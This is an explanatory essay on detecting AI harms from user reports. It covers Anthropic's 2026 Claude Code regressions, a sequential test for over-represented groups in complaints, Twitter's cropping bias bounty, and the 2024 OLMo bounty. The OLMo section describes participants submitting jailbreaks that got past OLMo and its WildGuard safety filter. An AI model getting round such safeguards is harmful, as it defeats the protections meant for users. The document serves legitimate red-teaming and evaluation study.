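The 2026 complaints concerned Claude Code in particular. Such tools combine a model with a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, carries out its commands and manages how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of users' issue reports, explains that these tools differ from traditional software because the harness keeps reacting to model outputs that can vary from run to run. A small change in the harness can therefore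 look like a change in the model.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, identifies three changes of this sort. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. A dialog box in Claude Code announced the change, but users complained that the program felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the medium default, and the company restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

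On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it faster to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and some used up their usage allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

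On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April because it had made Claude worse at coding.

The idle-session bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff who used Claude Code for their own work. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug, one by suppressing it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

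Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) disagreed, based on his own use, in a blog post with the same title as the report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 idle sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in recent ones. If many customers work this way, a tester who starts a fresh session for each check will keep missing the faults those customers see.

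The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a problem only during the investigation, when it removed lines from the model's instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it meant that Claude solved 67 per cent of tasks instead of 70, engineers would need roughly 3,800 attempts with each version to detect it by the usual statistical standards, though fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

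Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then attributed the decline to changes it had made for users' benefit and listed in its changelog. Some customers felt "gaslit" by these answers and cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied being less than transparent. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the full explanation came seven weeks after the first change.

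### From a vague complaint to a usable one

An exchange on the forum Hacker News in April 2026 shows how a vague complaint can become useful. A user called koverstreet wrote that Claude was rushing to finish its work even at high effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, asked the user to run the /bug command the next time it happened and post the resulting ID, so that staff could see whether there was a fault or the behaviour was "within variance". He explained that the ID lets staff see the conversation but nothing else in the user's codebase.

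Another user, JamesSwift, posted the IDs of five transcripts. Cherny read them and ruled out the lower effort setting as the cause, because Anthropic's records showed that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to think, and suggested switching it off.

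JamesSwift tried this, still got poor results and sent more IDs, so the diagnosis was at best incomplete. Anthropic's report later that month listed three causes, and adaptive thinking was not one of them. Even so, the complaint that "Claude rushes" had become a claim engineers could check: Claude makes things up in turns where it does no reasoning.

The two episodes suggest four details that are worth asking for:

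- The time lets engineers compare a complaint with their record of changes. "Much worse since Friday" would have pointed to the server change of 29 August 2025.
- The model, version and platform narrow the search. In 2026, software that called Claude directly was unaffected, which pointed to the harness.
- A transcript, or an ID that leads to one, shows what the model did and lets staff look up the settings it was using.
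- An example from before the decline helps to show that something has changed, and that the task isn't simply hard.

A single before-and-after comparison can still mislead. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's report, a user called bityard described giving Claude an essay about an app and asking for a plan. The first plan was beautiful except for one part, where the essay had been ambiguous. Bityard fixed the ambiguity and started a new chat with the same settings. The next attempts were far worse, until one matched the first. If bityard had tried only twice, a week apart, the result would have looked like a decline.

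Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, claimed on the basis of 6,852 session files that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" (TechRadar, *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) sets out the same data in detail. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent, and users interrupted it more than six times as often.

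These measures are much more useful than a general sense of decline because they describe a specific change in behaviour and date it. But the two periods are hard to compare. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one. The user had also gone from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to more than five, and sometimes more than ten, across ten projects in March, so Claude was doing different work. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the lack of earlier detections means little unless someone also ran it on the old files. Claude wrote the analysis, as benvanik acknowledges.

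Cherny objected that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the interface, so an analysis of stored files might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This objection answers the analysis only in part, because the analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from an attached signature, whose length had closely tracked that of the reasoning when it was visible. The files Claude read can also be counted without seeing its reasoning.

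The dates are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. In the session files, the decline begins in mid-February, at least two weeks before the first of the three changes. Cherny noted that adaptive thinking had become the default on 9 February. That new default may have contributed, or the user's work may have become harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with the three causes, though Anthropic's report does not verify all her claims. That conclusion seems fair for March, but the three causes don't explain the decline in February.

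Nolan cites two other outside measurements, but they are less helpful because they measure different things over different periods and neither identifies a cause. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code, a figure that combined defects, security issues and completion rates. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of tasks, almost the same as the 51 per cent for the much older Opus 4.1.

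The analysis of session files also led benvanik to propose an early warning. When Claude stops too soon, users type things like "no, keep going". A company could count such corrections across all its users and investigate when the number rises. Software could count them without any employee reading a conversation, but it would still have to scan private text, which some customers may also object to.

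Anthropic gave users much of the credit for identifying the faults in both episodes. During the first, it thanked people in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs. In its 2026 report, it thanked those who had used /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online, and called them "the ones who ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

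### The promises of 2025 and the faults of 2026

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing their privacy. Seven months later, it explained another decline that its evaluations had missed. In the Hacker News discussion, a user called data-ottawa asked why the promised "Quality evaluations in more places" had not caught the idle-session bug or the change of instructions. The user had found a marked fall in satisfaction in their own logs and wondered what Claude Code's satisfaction survey had shown.

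The promised checks probably missed the new faults because these were in a different place. The 2025 faults were in the servers and chips that run the model, and the checks suited faults of that kind. In 2026 those systems were working. An evaluation that sent questions straight to the model would have bypassed the harness, and one that used only short, fresh sessions could not have triggered the idle-session bug.

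The recurrence therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promises, or that it was secretly saving computing power, a popular theory that Anthropic denies. Some evidence fits the theory. Anthropic admitted to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and two of the changes in 2026 reduced the amount of reasoning the model did or kept. But Anthropic announced the lower effort setting, and the idle-session bug wasted computing power by making the system reprocess text it would otherwise have stored.

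The second episode shows that Anthropic still depended on users to find faults in one part of its system after improving its evaluations in another. Its new promises cover more of the product. Anthropic says that more staff will use the exact public build, that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and that it will gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence. It also plans to improve its automated code review, after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the idle-session bug when given enough of the surrounding code. As one Hacker News user pointed out, code review would not have prevented the other two changes, because Anthropic made them on purpose.

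Users won't catch every fault either. A programmer watching Claude work can see it going wrong, but companies also run it in automated pipelines. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality there may stay hidden until several tasks later. As with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, it is also unclear how often similar complaints reveal a real fault.

### Whether a strict bug form would have worked

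Ordinary bug reporting works very well for some faults. On 31 January 2026, Claude Code version 2.1.27 was leaking memory, meaning it kept claiming more of the computer's memory without releasing it. Anthropic declared the problem resolved 48 minutes after announcing that it had identified the cause, according to its notice *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026). The notice named the faulty version, linked to a numbered GitHub report and specified which version to install.

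If Anthropic had accepted only reports with an expected result, a version number and steps that reliably reproduced the fault, even the Thai greeting would have been hard to report. It would have been the easiest of the six problems, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't be there, but a user who repeated the question would usually have got a normal answer. Users whose requests were misrouted would have had even less evidence, since they could not see which server had replied and the model's name had not changed.

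In hindsight, the steps to trigger the idle-session bug were clear. When a user left a session for an hour and then returned, Claude lost its earlier reasoning. A careful user might have worked this out and reported it. Engineers at Anthropic would then have tried the steps on their own computers, where unrelated experiments were hiding the bug, and might well have closed the report as impossible to reproduce.

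A bug report about the lower effort setting would have failed for a different reason, because Claude Code was doing what Anthropic intended. Cherny answered Laurenzo's GitHub report by explaining the recent changes and how to reverse them, and the report was closed. Hours later, he found the turns with no reasoning in JamesSwift's transcripts. The user nayroclade asked why he had not added this finding to the GitHub report, where people who didn't read Hacker News could find it.

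No individual user could have demonstrated the 3 per cent drop from the instruction about length. With a strict form, Anthropic would probably have caught the Thai characters and perhaps the idle-session bug, but rejected most complaints about the other four faults. Yet three of those four came from specific technical changes that engineers could reverse once they knew about them, and the compiler error was an ordinary bug. Users had no way of knowing this when they complained, and Anthropic had no way of knowing it for several weeks.

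## A statistical test for patterns in individual reports

The people who complained about Claude could not see how their complaints compared with everyone else's, and Anthropic was slow to find the pattern too. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues address this problem in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). They describe a statistical test that an organisation can run while reports are still coming in, and that flags a group when it sends far more than its share of them.

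Counting reports would not be enough. Reports arrive one at a time, so the organisation has to keep deciding whether it has seen enough to act. Most people who suffer a harm never report it. Some groups also report more readily than others, so a group that sends many reports may have suffered more harm or may just be more likely to report it.

### Comparing two shares

Suppose people over 65 make up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users, and the company collects reports of dangerous medical advice. If over-65s suffered this harm as often as other users and reported it as readily, they would send about 10 per cent of the reports.

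The paper writes a group's share of users as μ⁰ and its underlying share of reports as μ. Whoever runs the test also chooses a multiple, β, to allow for some difference between the two. The null hypothesis, which is the claim the test tries to reject, is then:

μ ≤ βμ⁰

If β is 1.5, the company tolerates up to 15 per cent of reports coming from over-65s and wants an alarm if the true share is higher.

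The company doesn't need to know how many harms go unreported, as long as harmed people in every group are equally likely to report them. Even if only one in a hundred writes in, each group's share of the reports stays the same, and the company just has to wait longer to collect enough reports.

### Checking after every report

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data once. If the analyst instead tests at ten evenly spaced points, using the 5 per cent level each time, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19 per cent. More frequent checks increase that chance.

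The version of the test that performed best overall in the paper avoids this problem by treating each report as a bet against the null hypothesis. The evidence starts at 1. After each report, the analyst multiplies it by:

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, a report from someone over 65 multiplies the evidence by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85.

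If over-65s really send 15 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays at fair odds and goes home if she reaches £20. If more than 5 per cent of such gamblers reached £20, gamblers would on average leave with more than £1, which is impossible at fair odds. So a company that raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks.

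Now suppose over-65s send 30 per cent of the reports. In a typical run of ten, three come from this group and the evidence roughly doubles. It reaches 20 after about 42 reports, though a real sequence could take more or fewer.

The largest bet, with λ at 1, can reduce the evidence even when a group's share of reports is above the tolerated level. If over-65s send 20 per cent of reports and the tolerated share is 15 per cent, this bet would typically halve the evidence over 100 reports. With λ at about 0.39 the evidence would grow, but it would take about 330 reports to reach 20. Nobody knows the true share in advance, so the paper's algorithm adjusts λ after every report.

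### Testing many groups at once

The company may not know which group to watch. If it tested 100 groups at the 5 per cent level, it could expect up to five false alarms. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error by the number of groups, a standard method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 groups, the evidence for any one group must reach 2,000 instead of 20.

In the example, over-65s would reach 2,000 after about 107 reports. The threshold is 100 times as high, but the wait is only about two and a half times as long, because the evidence grows by multiplication. This makes it practical for the company to test many groups, including overlapping ones such as women, over-65s and women over 65. It will usually find large groups first, since a small group sends fewer reports even when it is over-represented to the same degree.

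### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

The paper's first trial used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. Reporting is voluntary for patients but required of manufacturers and health professionals. In early 2021, doctors published case studies of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected.

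Dai and colleagues wanted to know how soon their test would have identified that group. They took the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, put them in order of arrival and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 10 per cent. These are the points at which the betting test would have raised an alarm in 2021:

| Tolerated multiple (β) | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
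|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The boys came later at least partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May.

This is an impressive result from so few reports, but the researchers searched for myocarditis because doctors had already noticed it. The trial therefore shows that the test can find who is affected once somebody has identified the harm. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex, but not for the two combined, so the researchers had to estimate some of the groups' shares by multiplying one share by the other.

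Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recommend VAERS as a model for AI because its staff look for patterns across reports. They contrast it with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, and the company must reply to the customer. But Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together, even though academics have found worrying trends in them. A feedback channel for AI could both look for patterns and get people a reply. Someone like Maria, who is worried about her brother, would want a reply as well as having her report included in the analysis.

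### Mortgage refusals

The second trial was harder because some reports did not describe the harm in question. Dai and colleagues used US mortgage data from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite having a low debt-to-income ratio. The data covered about 183,000 refused applicants at three of the largest lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

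No system had collected reports from these people, so the researchers simulated the reports. In one version, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10 per cent of those in the worst financial category did. Another version reversed these rates, so most reports came from people the lender had better reasons to refuse. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm and the relative risk of the group the test flagged, which is the group's true rate of harm divided by the average rate.

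| Tolerated multiple (β) | Healthy applicants report most | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 reports, relative risk 1.70 | 403 reports, relative risk 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 reports, relative risk 1.77 | 718 reports, relative risk 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 reports, relative risk 1.82 | 1,688 reports, relative risk 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 reports, relative risk 1.98 | 4,629 reports, relative risk 1.76 |

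In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test had still raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.

On average, the flagged groups had suffered more harm, even when most reports came from the wrong people. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the data used. A group that lenders refuse unfairly may also have a high refusal rate overall, so even mistaken reports would point towards it. The alarm also came sooner when the reports were worse, so a quick alarm does not indicate that the reports are reliable.

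The choice of β greatly affects the wait. An organisation can validly rerun the test on the same reports with a higher β, so it can start with a low multiple and raise it to learn how severe the disparity is.

The paper also evaluates two simpler tests based on running counts. When β was 1.2 and healthy applicants reported most, one needed 2,002 reports. The other needed only 85, but its error guarantee is approximate and it tended to flag groups that were less severely harmed.

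### When more reports mean more harm

An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among the reports. The degree of over-representation equals the group's relative risk multiplied by its relative readiness to report. If over-65s make up 10 per cent of users but send 30 per cent of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of three. They may suffer the harm three times as often as the average user, or suffer it equally often and report it three times as readily. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

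To draw a conclusion about harm, the organisation has to assume a limit, b, on how much more readily than average any group reports. An alarm then implies a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, if no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, an alarm at a β of 1.75 means that the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But if over-65s might report 1.5 times as readily as average, an alarm at a β of 1.5 is no evidence of extra harm.

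The paper also shows how to estimate the absolute rate of harm, but this requires stronger assumptions about how often people report when they have and haven't been harmed. In its example, harmed members of a group report at twice the population's average rate and unharmed members at exactly the average rate. An alarm at a β of 1.5 then implies that at least half the group has been harmed. If harmed members instead report at 100 times the average rate and unharmed members never report, the same alarm implies a rate of 1.5 per cent.

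Reporting can be extremely uneven. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback on software that writes up doctors' appointments in a large US hospital system. Of 470 doctors, 415 sent no written feedback, while one sent 151 of the 467 comments. When the researchers sorted the safety-related comments by topic, 17 per cent fell into a category about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist had written so many. The software may have been no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The doctors who sent no comments were not necessarily satisfied, since a doctor can correct a faulty note without reporting it.

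### Campaigns, publicity and duplicates

The limit on false alarms also requires that, if a group is not truly over-represented, the chance that the next report comes from it stays at or below the tolerated share, whatever reports came before. The paper's basic model meets this condition by treating reports as independent draws from one unchanging source.

Duplicate reports can easily cause a false alarm. In the example with λ at 1, thirteen consecutive reports from over-65s would raise the evidence from 1 to nearly 3,000, enough for an alarm even with 100 groups. One person could send that many in an evening. An organised campaign could also trigger an alarm with reports from different people, which would be harder to spot.

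A company could count each person only once but would lose information, because the doctor's 151 comments may describe 151 separate mistakes. It seems better to run the test both with and without repeat reports, and to investigate a sample of them before acting on an alarm. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to game a reporting system, and think only experience with a real system will show how serious the problem is.

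Publicity can distort the test's result even when every report is honest. If a magazine for retired people ran an article about dangerous medical advice from chatbots, more people over 65 would recognise the problem and report it. Their share of reports would rise even if the chatbot had not changed. Publicity that makes everyone equally more likely to report distorts the result much less, because the total rises but each group's share stays the same. This gives the test an advantage over tracking the volume of complaints.

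### What a feedback form would have to record

To run the test, a company needs to know which groups each affected person belongs to, in the same categories it uses for its whole user base. It also needs to record the kind of harm and the order of the reports, and to recognise repeat reporters. Maria's form should record her brother's age, because he was the one harmed. Many people would reasonably hesitate to give such details about a relative, and each question may put some of them off reporting.

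An outside organisation can't calculate whether over-65s are over-represented in the reports without knowing how many of them use the product. Developers would have to publish those figures and keep them up to date.

The test can also use groups that aren't demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine to find a manufacturing fault, and an AI company could test model versions or servers in the same way. In the earlier invented example based on Anthropic's misrouted requests, the faulty servers handled 0.8 per cent of sessions but produced about 7.5 per cent of complaints. With 100 groups and a β of 2, the test would typically raise an alarm after about 210 of that day's 5,360 complaints. The company would have to record the server in each report automatically.

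Versions also matter because an update that makes a chatbot flatter everyone equally doesn't change any age group's share of reports, so a test of age groups will probably miss it. A company that releases the update to some users first can compare those users' share of complaints with their share of use. This would still depend on users recognising flattery as a problem, which Daniel did only after a month.

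### Use with AI systems

A related method looks for changes over time. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their software learns recurring topics from the posts, and a sequential test checks whether a chosen topic has become more common. They ran the test on the old posts in order. By October 2024, five months before the strange emails reached Sam Altman, it had detected a rise in emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for therapy or companionship.

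Because the software finds the topics itself, this method suits harms that nobody has thought to put on a form. But the researchers ran it in hindsight, and emotional engagement is not always harmful, as some of the posts described ChatGPT as a great help. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and they post about what seems worth sharing. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. Researchers can therefore use the posts to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how many ChatGPT users are affected.

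No AI developer appears to have publicly reported using the group test on complaints about its own products. In the June 2026 revision of their proposal, Dai and colleagues write that they know of no public system in mainstream use for AI that pools individual reports in this way. The hospital study pooled real reports, but it sorted them by topic and did not run the sequential test. Anthropic's Clio system groups Claude conversations by topic, whether or not anyone has complained about them. A developer could be running such a test privately, since it already has the reports and knows who its users are.

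## Paying outsiders to report harms: Twitter in 2021 and OLMo in 2024

The statistical test in the previous section can detect patterns in reports that people have already sent. An organisation can also pay outsiders to find a pattern of harm and prove it. Twitter did this in August 2021 with a week-long contest to find biases in the software that cropped its users' photos. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, did the same for two days with its language model OLMo. Both adapted the security bug bounty and had to decide what made a report valid when it didn't involve breaking into a system.

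### Complaints about cropped photos

From 2018, Twitter used a machine-learning model to choose which part of a photo appeared in its preview. The model gave each region a saliency score, which predicted where people would look first, and Twitter's software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the software favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), other users spent the weekend testing it on photos of people of different races, genders and ages.

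These posts got Twitter's attention, but they were weak evidence of a general bias, because people are more likely to share a crop that looks racist than one that looks fair. Some users recognised this. One pointed out that a single example could not establish a systematic difference, and another ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021).

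Twitter had run its own test before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces into one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black faces, white with Indian, white with Asian, and men with women. They found no racial or gender bias. The company conceded that it should have published the method so that outsiders could repeat the test.

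After the complaints, Twitter's researchers tested the model on a larger set of images. If it treated two groups equally, it would favour each half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports an 8 per cent difference from parity in favour of women over men, and a 4 per cent difference in favour of white people over Black people. The racial difference was 7 per cent among women and 2 per cent among men.

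Differences this small are easy to miss. If 4 per cent means that white faces won 54 of every 100 comparisons, a test with 200 trials had only about a one in five chance of detecting a statistically significant bias. Twitter's staff could therefore have run the first test honestly and still missed the bias.

Users had also complained that some crops centred on a woman's chest or legs. The new test didn't find this to be a general problem. In about three of every 100 photos, for men and women alike, the software centred the crop somewhere other than the head, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt.

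Yee and her co-authors, who worked at Twitter, trace part of the disparity to the rule that the crop centres on the highest-scoring point. Even if one face scores 0.81 and another 0.80, the crop centres on the first every time and may cut out the second. They also argue that the cropping would have been a problem even with equal results, because people would still have had no say in how their photos looked.

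Twitter largely accepted this argument. By May 2021 its phone apps showed photos of standard proportions in full, and users could see before posting how a photo would appear. Twitter therefore didn't have to define a fair crop. A chatbot developer rarely has such a simple solution, since it can't stop the chatbot from writing answers.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Yee thought the study was too limited, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. She wanted a formal way for outsiders to raise concerns that her team had not considered. The team was called META, for Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability. Its director, Rumman Chowdhury, proposed a bounty, and the team had about four weeks to organise it for DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

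Twitter (2021) opened the contest to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bounty platform. Twitter supplied the cropping model and its code, so participants could run it on as many images as they liked on their own computers. It also warned them not to submit reports of bias to its security bounty, where staff would close them as "Not Applicable".

The hardest part was the scoring rubric, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The rubric had to be concrete enough for judges to compare entries, but broad enough to cover harms nobody had predicted. Points varied by type of harm. The rubric covered unintentional harm, which a user might cause by posting a normal photo, and intentional harm, which someone might cause with a specially designed image. Entrants could also earn points for explaining why a bias mattered, for showing that it affected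 more than one marginalised community, and for the number of people affected.

Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy organisation, praised much of the rubric but objected to rewarding the number of people affected. Costanza-Chock pointed out that small groups sometimes suffer the worst harms, and that this scoring would discourage research on transgender people, for example. A company with limited staff could use the number of people affected to decide which faults to repair first, without also using it to decide what people should look for.

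The judges awarded five prizes, worth $7,000 in total:

- **First prize ($3,500):** Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, generated artificial faces and altered them to raise their saliency scores. The higher-scoring faces tended to be slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine.
- **Second prize:** HALT AI studied photos of groups. The model rarely picked people with white hair as the most salient, and it also tended to leave out people with disabilities.
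- **Third prize:** Roya Pakzad used bilingual memes to show that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic.
- **Most innovative:** An entrant who tested emojis found that the model preferred those with lighter skin.
- **Most generalisable:** One entry showed that adding simple padding around an image could prevent the crop.

Kulynych compared versions of the same face, so he could more easily tell which changes affected the score than if he had compared photographs of different people, which may also differ in lighting or background.

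The team had received eight entries by the Friday evening when the contest closed. By the next morning it had about four times as many, and less than 48 hours to grade them. The team thought some important findings had scored too low, so it added honourable mentions on the spot. The rubric made entries comparable, but it evidently missed some of what its designers cared about.

Several entries reported similar harms. A security bounty usually pays only the first person to report a fault, but here the repetition was useful. HALT AI used a different method from Kulynych, and its finding about white hair supported Kulynych's finding about age, which made it less likely that either result came from a quirk of the test.

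Kendra Clarke, a member of the ethics team, said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril estimates that the whole prize fund would have paid a software engineer for about two weeks. Roughly 25 participants received nothing, although they too might have found new biases. Winners received $1,400 on average, which he compares with an average of more than $10,000 for a security bug. The $10,000 figure looks high for an ordinary bounty, since OpenAI's average security payout in early 2026 was below $600. Still, the prize fund was only about $230 per entry.

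Kayser-Bril also notes that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which outsiders could already have tested by posting photos. The algorithms that ordered people's timelines or chose their advertisements stayed closed. Twitter had already removed most of the cropping, so the contest's findings were more useful to other companies than to Twitter. Twitter concluded that the model had learned its biases from publicly available eye-tracking data, which anyone else building a similar model might use.

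### What became of bias bounties

Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and about a week later the company dismissed all but one member of META, according to Business Insider. The last member left later in November. The company, now called X, still runs a security bounty. In rules dated March 2025 and still in force in June 2026, X excludes "model issues" and tells people to email them to xAI's safety team. It aims to give security reporters a first response within two business days, but sets no such target for reports about models.

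Other companies took up the idea more slowly than some people expected. The research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* Three years later, Piao and colleagues found that few AI vendors accepted reports of discrimination through their vulnerability programmes.

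Bias bounties continued mainly outside the large companies. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury co-founded, announced ten of them with support from Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that could predict whether a prompt would make a language model produce biased or false answers. Humane Intelligence still appears to run such contests, designing each one with a partner. These contests can help people maintain their skills, but a non-profit can't make a partner act on the results.

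### OLMo's documentation as the specification

Twitter's judges had trouble deciding what to compare a model's behaviour with, and the 2024 contest at DEF CON tried to solve that problem. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants wrote 200 reports on OLMo. Many of its authors built the model or judged the reports, so the paper is the organisers' own account, though a fairly candid one.

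To win a bounty, a participant had to show that OLMo's documentation needed to change. The organisers wrote a model card that combined test results with a statement of OLMo's purpose. In it, they claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a second model, WildGuard, blocked harmful ones. They deliberately claimed more than the models could achieve so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

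OLMo's model card served as the specification that reports about AI behaviour usually lack. Daniel, who complained that a chatbot had flattered him about his café, could write only "honest advice" under expected behaviour, but an OLMo participant could quote a sentence from the model card and show that it was false. The judges then assessed whether the problem was significant, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the documentation.

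A report went through these steps:

1. The participant questioned OLMo, usually through a web page built by the security company Dreadnode. Those with programming skills could instead submit results in a standard format from the UK AI Safety Institute.
2. The participant wrote a report arguing that the prompts and answers contradicted the model card.
3. The report went to Bugcrowd, where the judges could ask questions and request more evidence.
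4. The judges made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed them.
5. If they accepted the report, the participant received a bounty, and the judges decided whether to amend the model card.

The software recorded every prompt and answer, which made it much harder for participants to hide the tests OLMo had passed. Suppose that, according to the card, WildGuard misses only 2 per cent of harmful prompts, and a participant finds a topic on which it misses seven out of 100. If the card is correct, the chance of a result that bad is about 0.4 per cent. But if the participant tried 50 topics and reported only the worst, the chance of at least one such result is about 18 per cent. A judge who can see all 50 sets of results can allow for this.

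### Single failures and systematic flaws

McGregor and colleagues required evidence of a systematic failure, because people expect a language model to fail sometimes, but they don't give a fixed sample size or significance level. Reports were most often rejected because they demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

Many participants found this frustrating because they were used to security, where a single successful break-in is enough to prove a flaw. One security engineer kept submitting individual jailbreaks. During the first day the judges responded by offering $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks for $50 each. Someone who could produce one every ten minutes would have earned $300 an hour. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

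The engineer was annoyed again, but he talked to the judges and learned to produce more general evidence. He eventually earned $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the greatest body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the small early payments and the later, stricter rule. They advise rewarding individual examples but limiting the number of examples that people can claim for.

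The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available, so the engineer won nearly a third of the payout. The paper doesn't give the number of accepted reports, but if every payment other than the engineer's bonus was $50 or $500, the organisers paid for between 20 and 110 reports.

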